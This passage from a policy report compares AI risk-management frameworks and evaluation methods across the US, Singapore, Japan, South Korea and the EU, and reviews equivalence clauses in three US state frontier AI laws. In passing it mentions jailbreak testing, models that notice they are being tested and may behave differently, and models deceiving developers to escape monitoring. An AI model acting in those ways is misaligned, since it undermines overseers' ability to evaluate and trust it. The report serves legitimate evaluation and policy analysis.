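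The report alone can't show that Larch has met Govern 1. AI Verify has no pass mark, so Larch could tick "No" for every item in the table and still produce a report. Larch may also have completed the report without any outsider checking the evidence. Govern 1 covers how a whole organisation works, while the report is mainly about one system. An auditor with the answers and the documents behind them could give Larch credit for the last two rows, but would need more evidence for the other three.

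### Japan's two crosswalks

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024, are voluntary advice for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) and NIST compared the terminology of the guidelines and the AI RMF in April 2024, and their concepts in September. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) doesn't explain the split, but it makes sense to compare definitions first, because words that the two texts use differently could otherwise lead to false matches between concepts.

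The AI RMF and the Japanese guidelines define "accuracy" differently. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* gives the AI RMF's definition, which is how close results are to the true values. In the Japanese guidelines, accuracy means that the AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements". Suppose a shop needs a model that sorts 80% of its emails correctly and gets one that sorts 82%, while a hospital needs a model that reads 99.5% of its scans correctly and gets one that reads 99%. The hospital's model is more accurate in NIST's sense, but only the shop's is accurate in the Japanese sense. An American reader who learns that a Japanese company's model is "accurate" therefore needs to see both the requirement and the measured rate.

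The terminology crosswalk also shows gaps in both frameworks. The Japanese guidelines don't define validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and don't clearly mention resilience. The AI RMF doesn't define four of the Japanese terms: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* is less informative. It takes 39 topics from NIST's Playbook, a companion to the AI RMF, and lists where each text covers them. For 33 of the topics, the only comparison is "No differences noted". These include validity and reliability (which covers accuracy) and security and resilience, although the first crosswalk found differences in both areas. They also include governance, where a single row covers all 19 Govern subcategories. According to a footnote, the phrase means only that the mappers identified no major conceptual differences, but a company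 could easily conclude from it that there is no need to read the Japanese text.

The other six rows are much more useful because they include at least a sentence of explanation. For example, NIST emphasises shutting down an AI system safely when it is retired, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what the company discloses to stakeholders afterwards. A company that has done one can see what it still has to do for the other.

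Because the topics come from NIST, fair competition and innovation have no row of their own. The row on security cites section 2.C.8 of the guidelines, on education and literacy, and omits 2.C.5, on security, which seems to be a mistake.

Both crosswalks are based on the first edition of the guidelines, which the ministries have since revised. Version 1.1 dates from March 2025, according to the Japanese national research institute AIST (2025). A reference list dated 31 March from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) suggests a newer edition now exists.

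### South Korea's two directions

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a South Korean standards and certification organisation, has a guidebook for developing trustworthy AI. The guidebook's 67 verification items are all questions, such as "Have you formed an AI governance group?" TTA consulted NIST when it wrote the crosswalk between the guidebook and the AI RMF (listed in NIST, 2024). The crosswalk has one table that starts from the guidebook and another that starts from the AI RMF.

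In the first table, 63 of the 67 Korean items have a match in the AI RMF, but the second table marks 19 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories "No equivalent item". A company that completed the whole guidebook would still leave about a quarter of the subcategories uncovered, including setting a risk tolerance (Map 1.5), documenting test sets and metrics (Measure 2.1) and deciding whether a system should go ahead (Manage 1.1).

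Four links appear only in the first table because, according to a note, the Korean item is a subset of a broader NIST subcategory. For example, internal guidelines on AI governance count towards Govern 6.1, on third-party risks, but the second table doesn't list them there because they would cover too little of it. This is a simple version of the set relations described earlier, and it shows that a link doesn't always work equally well both ways.

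TTA should have used the note more often. In the second table, the only match for Measure 2.6, on safety, is an item about obtaining a simulator if the system needs a virtual test environment. A company could do this without setting any limit on risk. Measure 2.10, on privacy, has two matches, both about selecting "protected attributes". In work on bias, this term usually means characteristics such as sex and race, so a company could complete both items without checking whether its model reveals people's addresses. TTA may have matched them by mistake because of the word "protected", and the matches remained after its consultation with NIST.

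### How the crosswalks compare

| Crosswalk | Author | Direction | Detail | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, October 2023 | NIST and IMDA | From the AI RMF | 19 categories | None marked |
| Singapore, May 2025 | IMDA | From the Generative AI Profile | 212 actions | None; every action has a match |
| Japan, April 2024 | Japan AISI and NIST | Definitions side by side | Seven groups of terms, plus four Japanese terms | Marked on both sides |
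| Japan, September 2024 | Japan AISI and NIST | From NIST's topics | 39 topics | Six topics with differences explained |
| South Korea, December 2024 | TTA, consulting NIST | Both | 67 items and 72 subcategories | 4 items and 19 subcategories without a match |

The entries on risk tolerance help show how willing the mappers were to mark a gap. In Singapore's second crosswalk, every action under Govern 1.3 has a match. The Japanese row on risk tolerance reads "No differences noted", although it cites only one entry in an appendix to the guidelines. South Korea's TTA marked both Govern 1.3 and Map 1.5 as having no equivalent. The three frameworks differ, so all three answers could be right, but a company would learn only from TTA's that it has more work to do.

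The Korean crosswalk is therefore the most useful of the five for planning, despite its weak rows. A better crosswalk would also map in both directions and mark gaps, but it would add short explanations like those in Japan's six good rows and map individual actions, as Singapore's second crosswalk does.

By cooperating, NIST and its counterparts produced definitions that each side could check, but the tables still contained plain mistakes and became outdated. As of June 2026, NIST's list had no revised version of any of the five crosswalks and no newer crosswalk with another country. The cooperation may have affected AI Verify most, because IMDA could close gaps by changing its own framework.

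### Have the crosswalks saved companies money?

Singapore's government has made the strongest claims. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), a press release from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), announced that the first crosswalk had made the two countries' frameworks "interoperable" and would reduce compliance costs. IMDA also presented it as a step towards lower costs for industry. Japan AISI reported that its own crosswalks had confirmed interoperability with the United States on AI risk management. In all these cases, the governments had only compared texts and had not agreed to accept each other's test results or audits.

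The AI Verify Foundation invited organisations to use AI Verify to meet the outcomes it shares with the AI RMF, and to describe their experience. But no company appears to have published an account of using any of the five crosswalks to avoid work, though some may have done so privately. No government appears to have published a figure for the hours or money saved.

According to the AI Verify Foundation, people from more than 30 organisations took part in a pilot between March and May 2025, in which companies using generative AI worked with specialist testing firms. The pilot is evidence that companies in Singapore want testing, but it does not show whether they use crosswalks.

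Japan AISI is the clearest user of these crosswalks so far. It drew on its comparison with the AI RMF when it developed guides to safety evaluation and red teaming. It also suggests using the AI RMF to link the Japanese guidelines to those of other countries, but that would mean joining two crosswalks, which carries the risks described earlier.

Any saving is limited because the AI RMF, AI Verify and the Japanese guidelines are all voluntary. A company saves work only if it would otherwise have prepared for two of them separately, perhaps because customers in both countries ask for them. IMDA could measure the saving by asking ten companies with AI Verify reports to document how they meet Govern 1, giving the crosswalk to five of them, and comparing the two groups' hours and mistakes. Counting only the hours would be misleading, since a company that relied on the Korean table for Measure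 2.10 would finish sooner but might know nothing about its privacy risks.

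## When evaluation results from different countries can be compared

The crosswalks described so far compare the texts of frameworks. Even when two texts have identical requirements, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, laboratories that follow them faithfully can report results that are not comparable.

Suppose a laboratory in London and another in Singapore both measure how well the same open-weight model can hack. They could differ in all of these ways:

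| Source of difference | London | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Construct (the ability being measured) | Finding flaws in software | Breaking into a network |
| Items | 40 professional-level tasks | 79 easier tasks |
| Prompts | One line of instruction | A page of advice |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Maximum |
| Tools | A command line | A command line and hacking software |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
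| Serving provider | The laboratory's own servers | A cloud company that runs a compressed copy |
| Grader | A program that checks for a secret code | Another language model |
| Aggregation | Average of all attempts | Solved if any of five attempts succeeds |

With safeguards on, a refusal counts as a failure, so London's score depends on both what the model can do and how often it refuses. An official who sees only hacking scores of 30% and 83% can't tell which of the nine differences caused the gap.

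The Network measured some of these effects in its first joint test, in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The model still scored only 89.9% in Singapore's test, against 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. Once they had fixed these differences, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%, which means the set-up had caused more than half of the model's apparent errors there.

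Debugging could not remove the differences on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions and got scores of 73.3 and 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer improving its instructions, and got 82.7. The American score is the better guide to what the model can do with careful instructions, while the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would get.

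Both tests were old and easy, and the members chose them to study procedure. But school arithmetic is about the easiest thing to compare, because every answer is either right or wrong. A gap of 6.5 points there suggests that laboratories' results could differ by much more when they test agents' ability to hack.

### One attempt or five

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. A laboratory in London counts single attempts and reports 30%. A laboratory in Singapore gives the model five attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, a measure evaluators call pass@5. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the Singapore laboratory reports 83%. If both governments require stronger safeguards for models that score above 50%, this model needs them in Singapore but not in London. A third laboratory that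 requires success in most of the five attempts would report 16%.

The right measure depends on the risk being assessed. A criminal who can attack a company repeatedly without being noticed needs only one success, so pass@5 is the better measure, though it may understate the risk. The single-attempt figure is better for an assistant that gets one chance to move a customer's money correctly.

An official can't convert between single-attempt and pass@5 scores from the averages alone. Suppose two models attempt the same ten tasks. The first has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while the second always solves the same three and never solves the other seven. Both average 30% on single attempts, but under pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, the first should reach about 83% and the second stays at 30%. To make the conversion possible, a laboratory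 has to publish the result of each attempt at each task.

### An eight-point lead

Suppose instead that the two laboratories use identical methods to test different models. Each draws its own 100 items at random from the same large pool and gives its model one attempt per item. One model scores 50% and the other 58%.

The standard error, the usual measure of how far a score would vary with a new sample, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of items. It is 5.0 points for the first score and 4.9 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(5.0² + 4.9²), or about 7.0 points, so the eight-point lead is 1.1 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. Each laboratory would need roughly 300 items for an eight-point gap to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

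Testing both models on the same 100 items would help, because neither could then benefit from an easier sample. Suppose both models solve 46 of the items, only the second solves another 12, and only the first solves another 4. The scores are again 50% and 58%, but the standard error of the difference falls to 3.9 points, so the second model's 8-point lead is about two standard errors.

Whether the choice of test questions should count as a source of uncertainty depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar questions that the set could have contained.

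Some of the variation in results comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the rest comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Call these B and W. With n questions and k attempts at each, the uncertainty is roughly:

- Benchmark accuracy: variance = W / (n × k)
- Generalised accuracy: variance = B / n + W / (n × k)

Suppose there are 100 questions, B is 0.15 and W is 0.10. With one attempt per question, the standard errors are 3.2 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 for generalised accuracy. With ten attempts, they fall to 1.0 and 4.0. Repeating the test therefore gives a much more precise estimate of how well the model does on those 100 questions, but only a slightly more precise estimate of how it would do on others. Two laboratories with the same data could correctly disagree about whether one model had beaten another if one meant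 benchmark accuracy and the other meant generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite) and analysed the results with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question from all the results together. In its simplest form, log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, where p is the chance of a correct answer. A model with ability 1 would have a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method gave narrower margins of error than plain averages, but it needs more assumptions. Laboratories in different countries could also use it to put their results on one scale, if they shared some questions and those questions were equally hard in each laboratory's set-up.

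NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the paper, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the fallacies task, the models were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. A laboratory that used pass@5, which counts the best of five attempts, would probably see the fallacy score rise more than the table score, even though the two tasks look equally hard by the average.

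### Joint tests in many languages and with agents

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the Network's second exercise, in which institutes from eight countries and the EU tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the models in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated one language each. Native speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks.

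A third language model also marked the answers. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. In Japan's breakdown, the automated judge accepted 359 of one model's 400 Japanese answers (90%), while the human markers accepted 319 (80%). For the other model, the figures were 97% and 93%. The gap between the two models was therefore 7.5 points under the automated judge and almost 13 points under the human markers. Subtracting a fixed correction from every automated score wouldn't remove this error.

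Human annotators also differ. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the English annotator thought the details were too thin to act on. The Japanese team also pointed out that the annotators could see the automated marks, which may have inflated the agreement between the two sets of marks.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same nine participants. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Two automated judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

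These pass rates are easy to misread because an agent could fail a harmless task by being incompetent as well as dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks. Suppose an agent does harm in two of ten tasks, fails to finish three others and completes five safely. Its pass rate is 50% under a rule like Singapore's. A laboratory that counted only harm as failure would report 80%, and either figure might be called a "safety score".

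Britain led the hacking tests, for which British, EU and Australian teams ran two open models on two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on starting settings and then varied one at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect by far. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened only one model's results. This is mildly encouraging, since laboratories that share a benchmark may not need to match every other setting. But both models failed most of Cybench, which limited how much the other settings could affect the results there.

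In the language and fraud tests, one institute ran most of the tests and the others mainly marked the output, so the exercises are better evidence about graders than about whether separate laboratories would get the same result. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the published roles of all ten members and found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running any, though they note that the reports may not mention it. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore's system ran and scored them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, yet the Kiswahili speakers who could best spot marking errors had little control over the marking. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. If a second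 institute then repeated a sample of each part, the exercises would also properly test whether results from different institutes are comparable.

The American institute helped lead the first exercise but isn't listed as a participant in either later report. Its only visible contribution to the third exercise was its version of Cybench, which the teams testing hacking used. The joint tests therefore provide little evidence on whether American and European teams would now agree when evaluating a hacking agent.

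### The Network's guide

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and have a program or a language model mark the answers.

Evaluators first decide why they are testing, then define what they want to measure and check that the benchmark measures it. For example, "hacking ability" is too vague, but "finding known types of flaw in web applications without human help" is specific enough to limit what anyone can claim from the score. Evaluators should also check that the benchmark isn't so easy that all strong models get nearly full marks, and that its questions haven't leaked into training data. The EU's Code of Practice sets similar requirements for validity.

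To keep results comparable, the Network advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the models they compare. It allows more flexibility in the prompts and settings used to generate answers, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. This is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the SQuAD problem, because two laboratories could follow the guide and still get 73 and 83 if one had put more work into its prompts. Under the guide, evaluators should record every change and its effect, so a reader could at least see why the scores differ.

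If evaluators improve prompts on the same items that produce the final score, the score can overstate performance on new items. The guide therefore divides the items into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators look closely at two to five exploratory items, use 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keep 20–30% for the final evaluation.

Reserving items for the final evaluation makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. If 25 of 100 items remain for the final evaluation, a score of 50% has a standard error of ten points, and the difference between two laboratories' scores has a standard error of about 14 points. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. Laboratories that plan to compare results should agree on one split in advance. Otherwise each may report its final score on questions that the other used for tuning.

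Evaluators should report the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the serving provider and whether safeguards were on. The provider matters because it can serve the same model in compressed form or with a lower limit on input length. The guide also cites British evidence that larger computing budgets raise success rates in hacking tests. In the joint exercise, doubling the token limit (the amount of text a model may process) barely helped. Both findings could be right, since a weak model may stop making progress long before it reaches the limit, while a stronger one keeps improving.

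Evaluators should keep complete logs of what the model did and how the judge marked it, and record the versions of the model and the code. The teams found Singapore's error in the GSM8K test only because they could compare such logs. Logs can also show that a model found the answers online or remarked on being tested. If it remarked on being tested, it may behave differently in ordinary use.

The guide leaves out agents, red-teaming, expert assessment of specialised work, human uplift studies, propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) and the interpretation of results. For Larch 2, that excludes most of what governments want to know, including whether it can break into a network, its filters withstand attack, it helps a novice make a weapon and it tends to deceive its testers. The guide is a good basis for comparing exam-style scores, but it is not enough for most of the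 tests behind a release decision. According to AISI, the Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

### NIST's draft beside the Network's guide

The Network built its guide on NIST AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmark evaluations from January 2026, and in July it was still citing the draft. The two overlap heavily, with a few differences that a crosswalk should record:

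| Subject | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Network guide |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators |
| Agents | Included | Left out, though many practices apply |
| Adjusting prompts and settings | "Performance optimisation", one of four design principles | "Capability elicitation", with its own section |
| Analysing and reporting results | One of three main sections | Some advice on uncertainty and logs; interpretation left out |

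The Network states that capability elicitation is what NIST calls performance optimisation, so someone writing a crosswalk could mark the terms as equivalent, but each could still mislead readers. "Performance optimisation" sounds like an attempt to get the highest score, while "elicitation" suggests uncovering something hidden. Under the Network's definition, an evaluator elicits capability only to the level relevant to the question, which may be ordinary use. A laboratory that reports "we optimised performance" should therefore also state what level it was aiming for.

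An evaluator who follows the Network's guide will also need the third part of NIST's draft, or something like it, to decide what claims the scores support. Without such guidance, an eight-point lead on 100 items could be publicized without a margin of error.

### Objections to the NIST draft

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. The researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with a broken tool but failed when someone reworded the request. The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times (they used five), vary the wording and conditions, and report how severe the failures were.

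NIST said when it opened the consultation that it didn't plan to publish the comments, so its best available answer is in its earlier work. The draft lists the number of attempts among the settings to choose and mentions worst-case behaviour, and AI 800-3 shows how to separate a model's inconsistency from differences between questions. But repeated runs are easy to drop if they are optional and money is short, because five runs cost about five times as much as one. Princeton University has the stronger case for international comparisons, since nobody can convert a single-attempt score into a pass@5 score without repeated attempts.

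In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society groups object that the draft lets evaluators leave out tests for discrimination. The alliance had tested whether language models steered home buyers of different races towards different areas. The letter concludes that the evaluators' most important decision is their initial choice of what to measure. The groups want evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment to include tests for discrimination, and they want NIST to support benchmarks for those fields.

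NIST can fairly reply that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and that it expects to write guidance on other kinds of evaluation. A methods guide also doesn't need to tell every evaluator what to measure. Still, if many laboratories follow the draft and none measures discrimination, their results will be comparable on other subjects but won't cover the harm these groups worry about. The groups' main request seems unlikely to succeed, given the White House's instructions for revising the AI RMF.

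The letter also raises a problem that affects every automated comparison. If a provider withdraws the language model that a laboratory uses as its judge, later scores come from a different judge, and the laboratory can no longer follow the Network's rule that scoring should stay the same. Laboratories could reduce the problem by keeping the old answers and having the new judge mark them again, which would show how much the scores change.

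### Testing standards and programmes in progress

The ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 covers AI testing in its ISO/IEC 42119 series. Part 2 is a technical specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. It gives an overview of testing AI systems and builds on the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards. A part on red-teaming is also planned. A common testing process could give laboratories similar plans and records, but it wouldn't give them the same test items or graders. In the outline of its own testing standard, NIST asks reviewers how its approach would fit with "existing ISO/IEC guidance on AI testing". NIST needs a good answer before it submits a draft, or the committees could end up with two overlapping vocabularies for the same work.

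A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation chooses tests, called Events, and Tools, which together produce data on Blocks, the parts of the concept it wants to measure. A hospital and a bank could both use the framework well and have no comparable results. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that results for complete AI systems also depend heavily on their setting and are hard to compare between deployments, and it suggests shared reporting standards. For a frontier model that many governments want to examine, some fixed Events would be more useful than complete freedom to choose tests.

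NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, instead keeps almost everything about the test the same. Researchers volunteer their models for tests on data they haven't seen, and NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). This removes several of the differences listed in the table and makes it harder for test questions to leak into training. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet help compare test results on hacking or weapons. Other governments would also have to trust NIST's choice of secret data, or run similar programmes and exchange some of their secret data.

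The November 2026 uplift draft, SP 2400-801 in NIST's new numbering, covers uplift studies, which the Network's guide leaves out. Results from these studies can be hard to compare when participants have different starting levels, meaning how well they do with only the usual resources, such as an internet search. Suppose one laboratory recruits novices, whose success rate at a task rises from 10% to 30% with AI, and another recruits biology graduates, whose rate rises from 40% to 60%. Both could report an uplift of 20 percentage points, although the novices' success rate tripled and the graduates' rose by half. A shared report would need to describe the participants, their training, the time allowed and both success rates.

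### Comparing tests that nobody can publish

Publishing every item, prompt and log would be the simplest way to make results comparable, but on the most dangerous subjects it would also release instructions for causing harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement within the Network that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but leaves open what evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be.

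*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute and published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators share information by default, at three levels of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material under controls, and developers get details of the weaknesses they need to fix. Evaluators who can't release a set of questions about weapons should still describe how they made and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

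Even harmless test questions may be withheld to keep them out of training data. ISED recommends keeping some of each benchmark private, but warns that only a large private share would reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Keeping more questions private also leaves fewer that another laboratory can use to repeat the result.

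Laboratories with secret tests could still check their methods against each other. Suppose AISI and the EU's AI Office both test an older open-weight model on the same 300 harmless hacking exercises and get 60% and 61%. They then test Larch 2 on their own secret exercises and get 40% and 70%. The close agreement on the shared exercises would suggest that the 30-point gap comes from differences in the secret exercises' difficulty or subject, and not from a basic mistake in how either laboratory ran or scored them. This evidence would be weaker if the secret tests used different tools or ran for days, since the shared exercises wouldn't have tested those conditions.

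The American classified benchmark is harder to fit into such an arrangement, because other governments may not learn what it contains or how the agencies score it. American testers could join the shared exercise without revealing anything about the classified benchmark. Even then, a foreign official couldn't rank a classified score for Larch 2 above or below AISI's 40%, though the score could be a reason to look more closely at the model's hacking ability.

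## When meeting one rule counts as meeting another

Suppose the UK's AISI and the EU's AI Office both test Larch 2's hacking ability and get the same score. An EU official may find the British result convincing, but she can't treat Larch's agreement with AISI as compliance with the AI Act unless EU law allows it.

Only a legislature or an authorised regulator can establish legal equivalence, where meeting one rule counts in law as meeting another. A crosswalk can't do this, even if it shows that two texts are identical. Similarly, a driver with a parking permit from one town can be fined in the next, even if both towns have the same permit rules. A crosswalk can help an authority decide whether to accept another text, but a company gets no legal benefit until the authority accepts it.

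### Federal standards in three state laws

Three American states have frontier AI laws under which meeting another rule can count as meeting their own. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes much of its text from SB 53. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

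All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include such a disaster, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

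Their equivalence clauses work in almost the same way. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets certain conditions. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal document instead of the corresponding state rules. From then on, the developer complies with state law to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates state law.

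| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the attorney general |
| Power or duty | "May", by regulation | "May", by regulation | "Shall", on its website |
| Incident reporting | Substantially equivalent to the state's rule, or stricter | Same | Same |
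| Purpose | Intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Same | Same, in ways substantially equivalent to the state act |
| Third-party audits | No condition | No condition | Must require audits substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter |
| What the federal standard replaces | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, but the state still gets copies | The whole act, read literally |

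A federal standard could qualify in some states but not others. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If a federal rule allowed ten days, California could designate it as stricter than its own. New York and Illinois would have to argue that ten days is "substantially equivalent" to three, which seems hopeless. A company that wants one procedure for all three states therefore needs a federal rule close to the 72-hour deadline. All three states also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

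The federal document doesn't have to be binding. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, point out that a federal agency without the power to override state law could still publish guidance on transparency and reporting, which states could then accept. Once Larch had declared that it would follow such guidance, California could penalise it for failing to do so, but the state could not enforce the guidance against companies that hadn't chosen it.

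Illinois's extra condition on audits follows from its own law, which requires a yearly independent audit. Without the condition, a developer could avoid the audit by choosing a federal standard that didn't include one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as going significantly further than the other two states by requiring this audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

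The Illinois clause has a drafting problem. A developer that meets the federal standard counts as complying with "this Act", which also covers whistleblowers, ownership disclosures and fees, but none of the conditions requires the federal standard to address them. Read literally, the clause might let Larch shut down its anonymous channel for worried employees because it had adopted a federal standard on incidents and audits. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* reads the clause more narrowly, as covering the safety framework, audits and incident reporting. A court might well agree, since a developer complies only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. The agency could settle this sooner by listing the duties that each designation replaces.

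Summaries of these clauses can be wrong. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe New York's clause as covering the state's transparency standard, but the statute limits the clause to incident reporting, so Larch would still have to publish its safety framework. The comparison table in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the clause as limited to incident reporting in all three states, which misses Illinois's wider scope and its condition on audits.

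None of the three clauses covers foreign rules, so following the EU's Code of Practice doesn't relieve Larch of any duty under them. As introduced, a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, does recognize EU rules. It would protect developers from liability for some disasters if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Alternatively, it could let a federal agency test its models, provided the government was free to release information about tests of publicly released models.

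### Would the unpublished federal framework qualify?

No state appears to have designated a federal standard yet. Morrison Foerster still describes designation as a future event, and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January. The obvious candidate is the voluntary testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026 but has not published.

| Condition | What outsiders know | Likely result |
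|---|---|---|
| It is a federal law, regulation or guidance document | Officials have finished a written framework | Arguably met |
| Its incident reporting is equivalent to the state's | Accounts describe testing before release, not reports of later incidents | Not met, as far as anyone can tell |
| It is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | It covers dangerous hacking ability | Probably met in California and New York, doubtful in Illinois |
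| It requires equivalent third-party audits (Illinois only) | Federal agencies do the testing, and companies take part voluntarily | Not met |

The framework would therefore probably fail in all three states. Even if the secret text had a good section on incidents, designating it would be awkward because California and New York would have to use a regulation and ask the public to comment on the equivalence of a document it can't read. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. State officials might get a confidential copy, but a judge or a smaller developer would still have trouble checking their conclusion.

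Secrecy would also affect competition. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right called in September for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. If a state designated the framework, only companies that had read it could safely choose it.

The White House Accord does include an outside auditor, but Illinois's wording seems to prevent a developer from using the framework for testing and the Accord for audits, because each designated document has to meet all the conditions itself. The Accord is also a voluntary agreement with companies, and it is unclear whether it counts as a federal guidance document.

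In Illinois, the agency "shall" designate at least one federal document, but it may not designate one that fails the conditions. The sensible reading is that it should set up the declaration process and wait until a document qualifies. Being voluntary wouldn't by itself disqualify the framework, since the states accept guidance, but a voluntary framework can hardly meet a condition that it "requires" audits.

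### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU makes much more systematic use of equivalence. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the company to have met the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A standard has to go through several steps to have this effect:

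1. The Commission formally asks the European standards bodies to write it.
2. CEN and CENELEC draft and adopt it, through the committee, enquiry and voting procedures described earlier.
3. The Commission checks whether the text meets its request and the law.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal of the European Union*.

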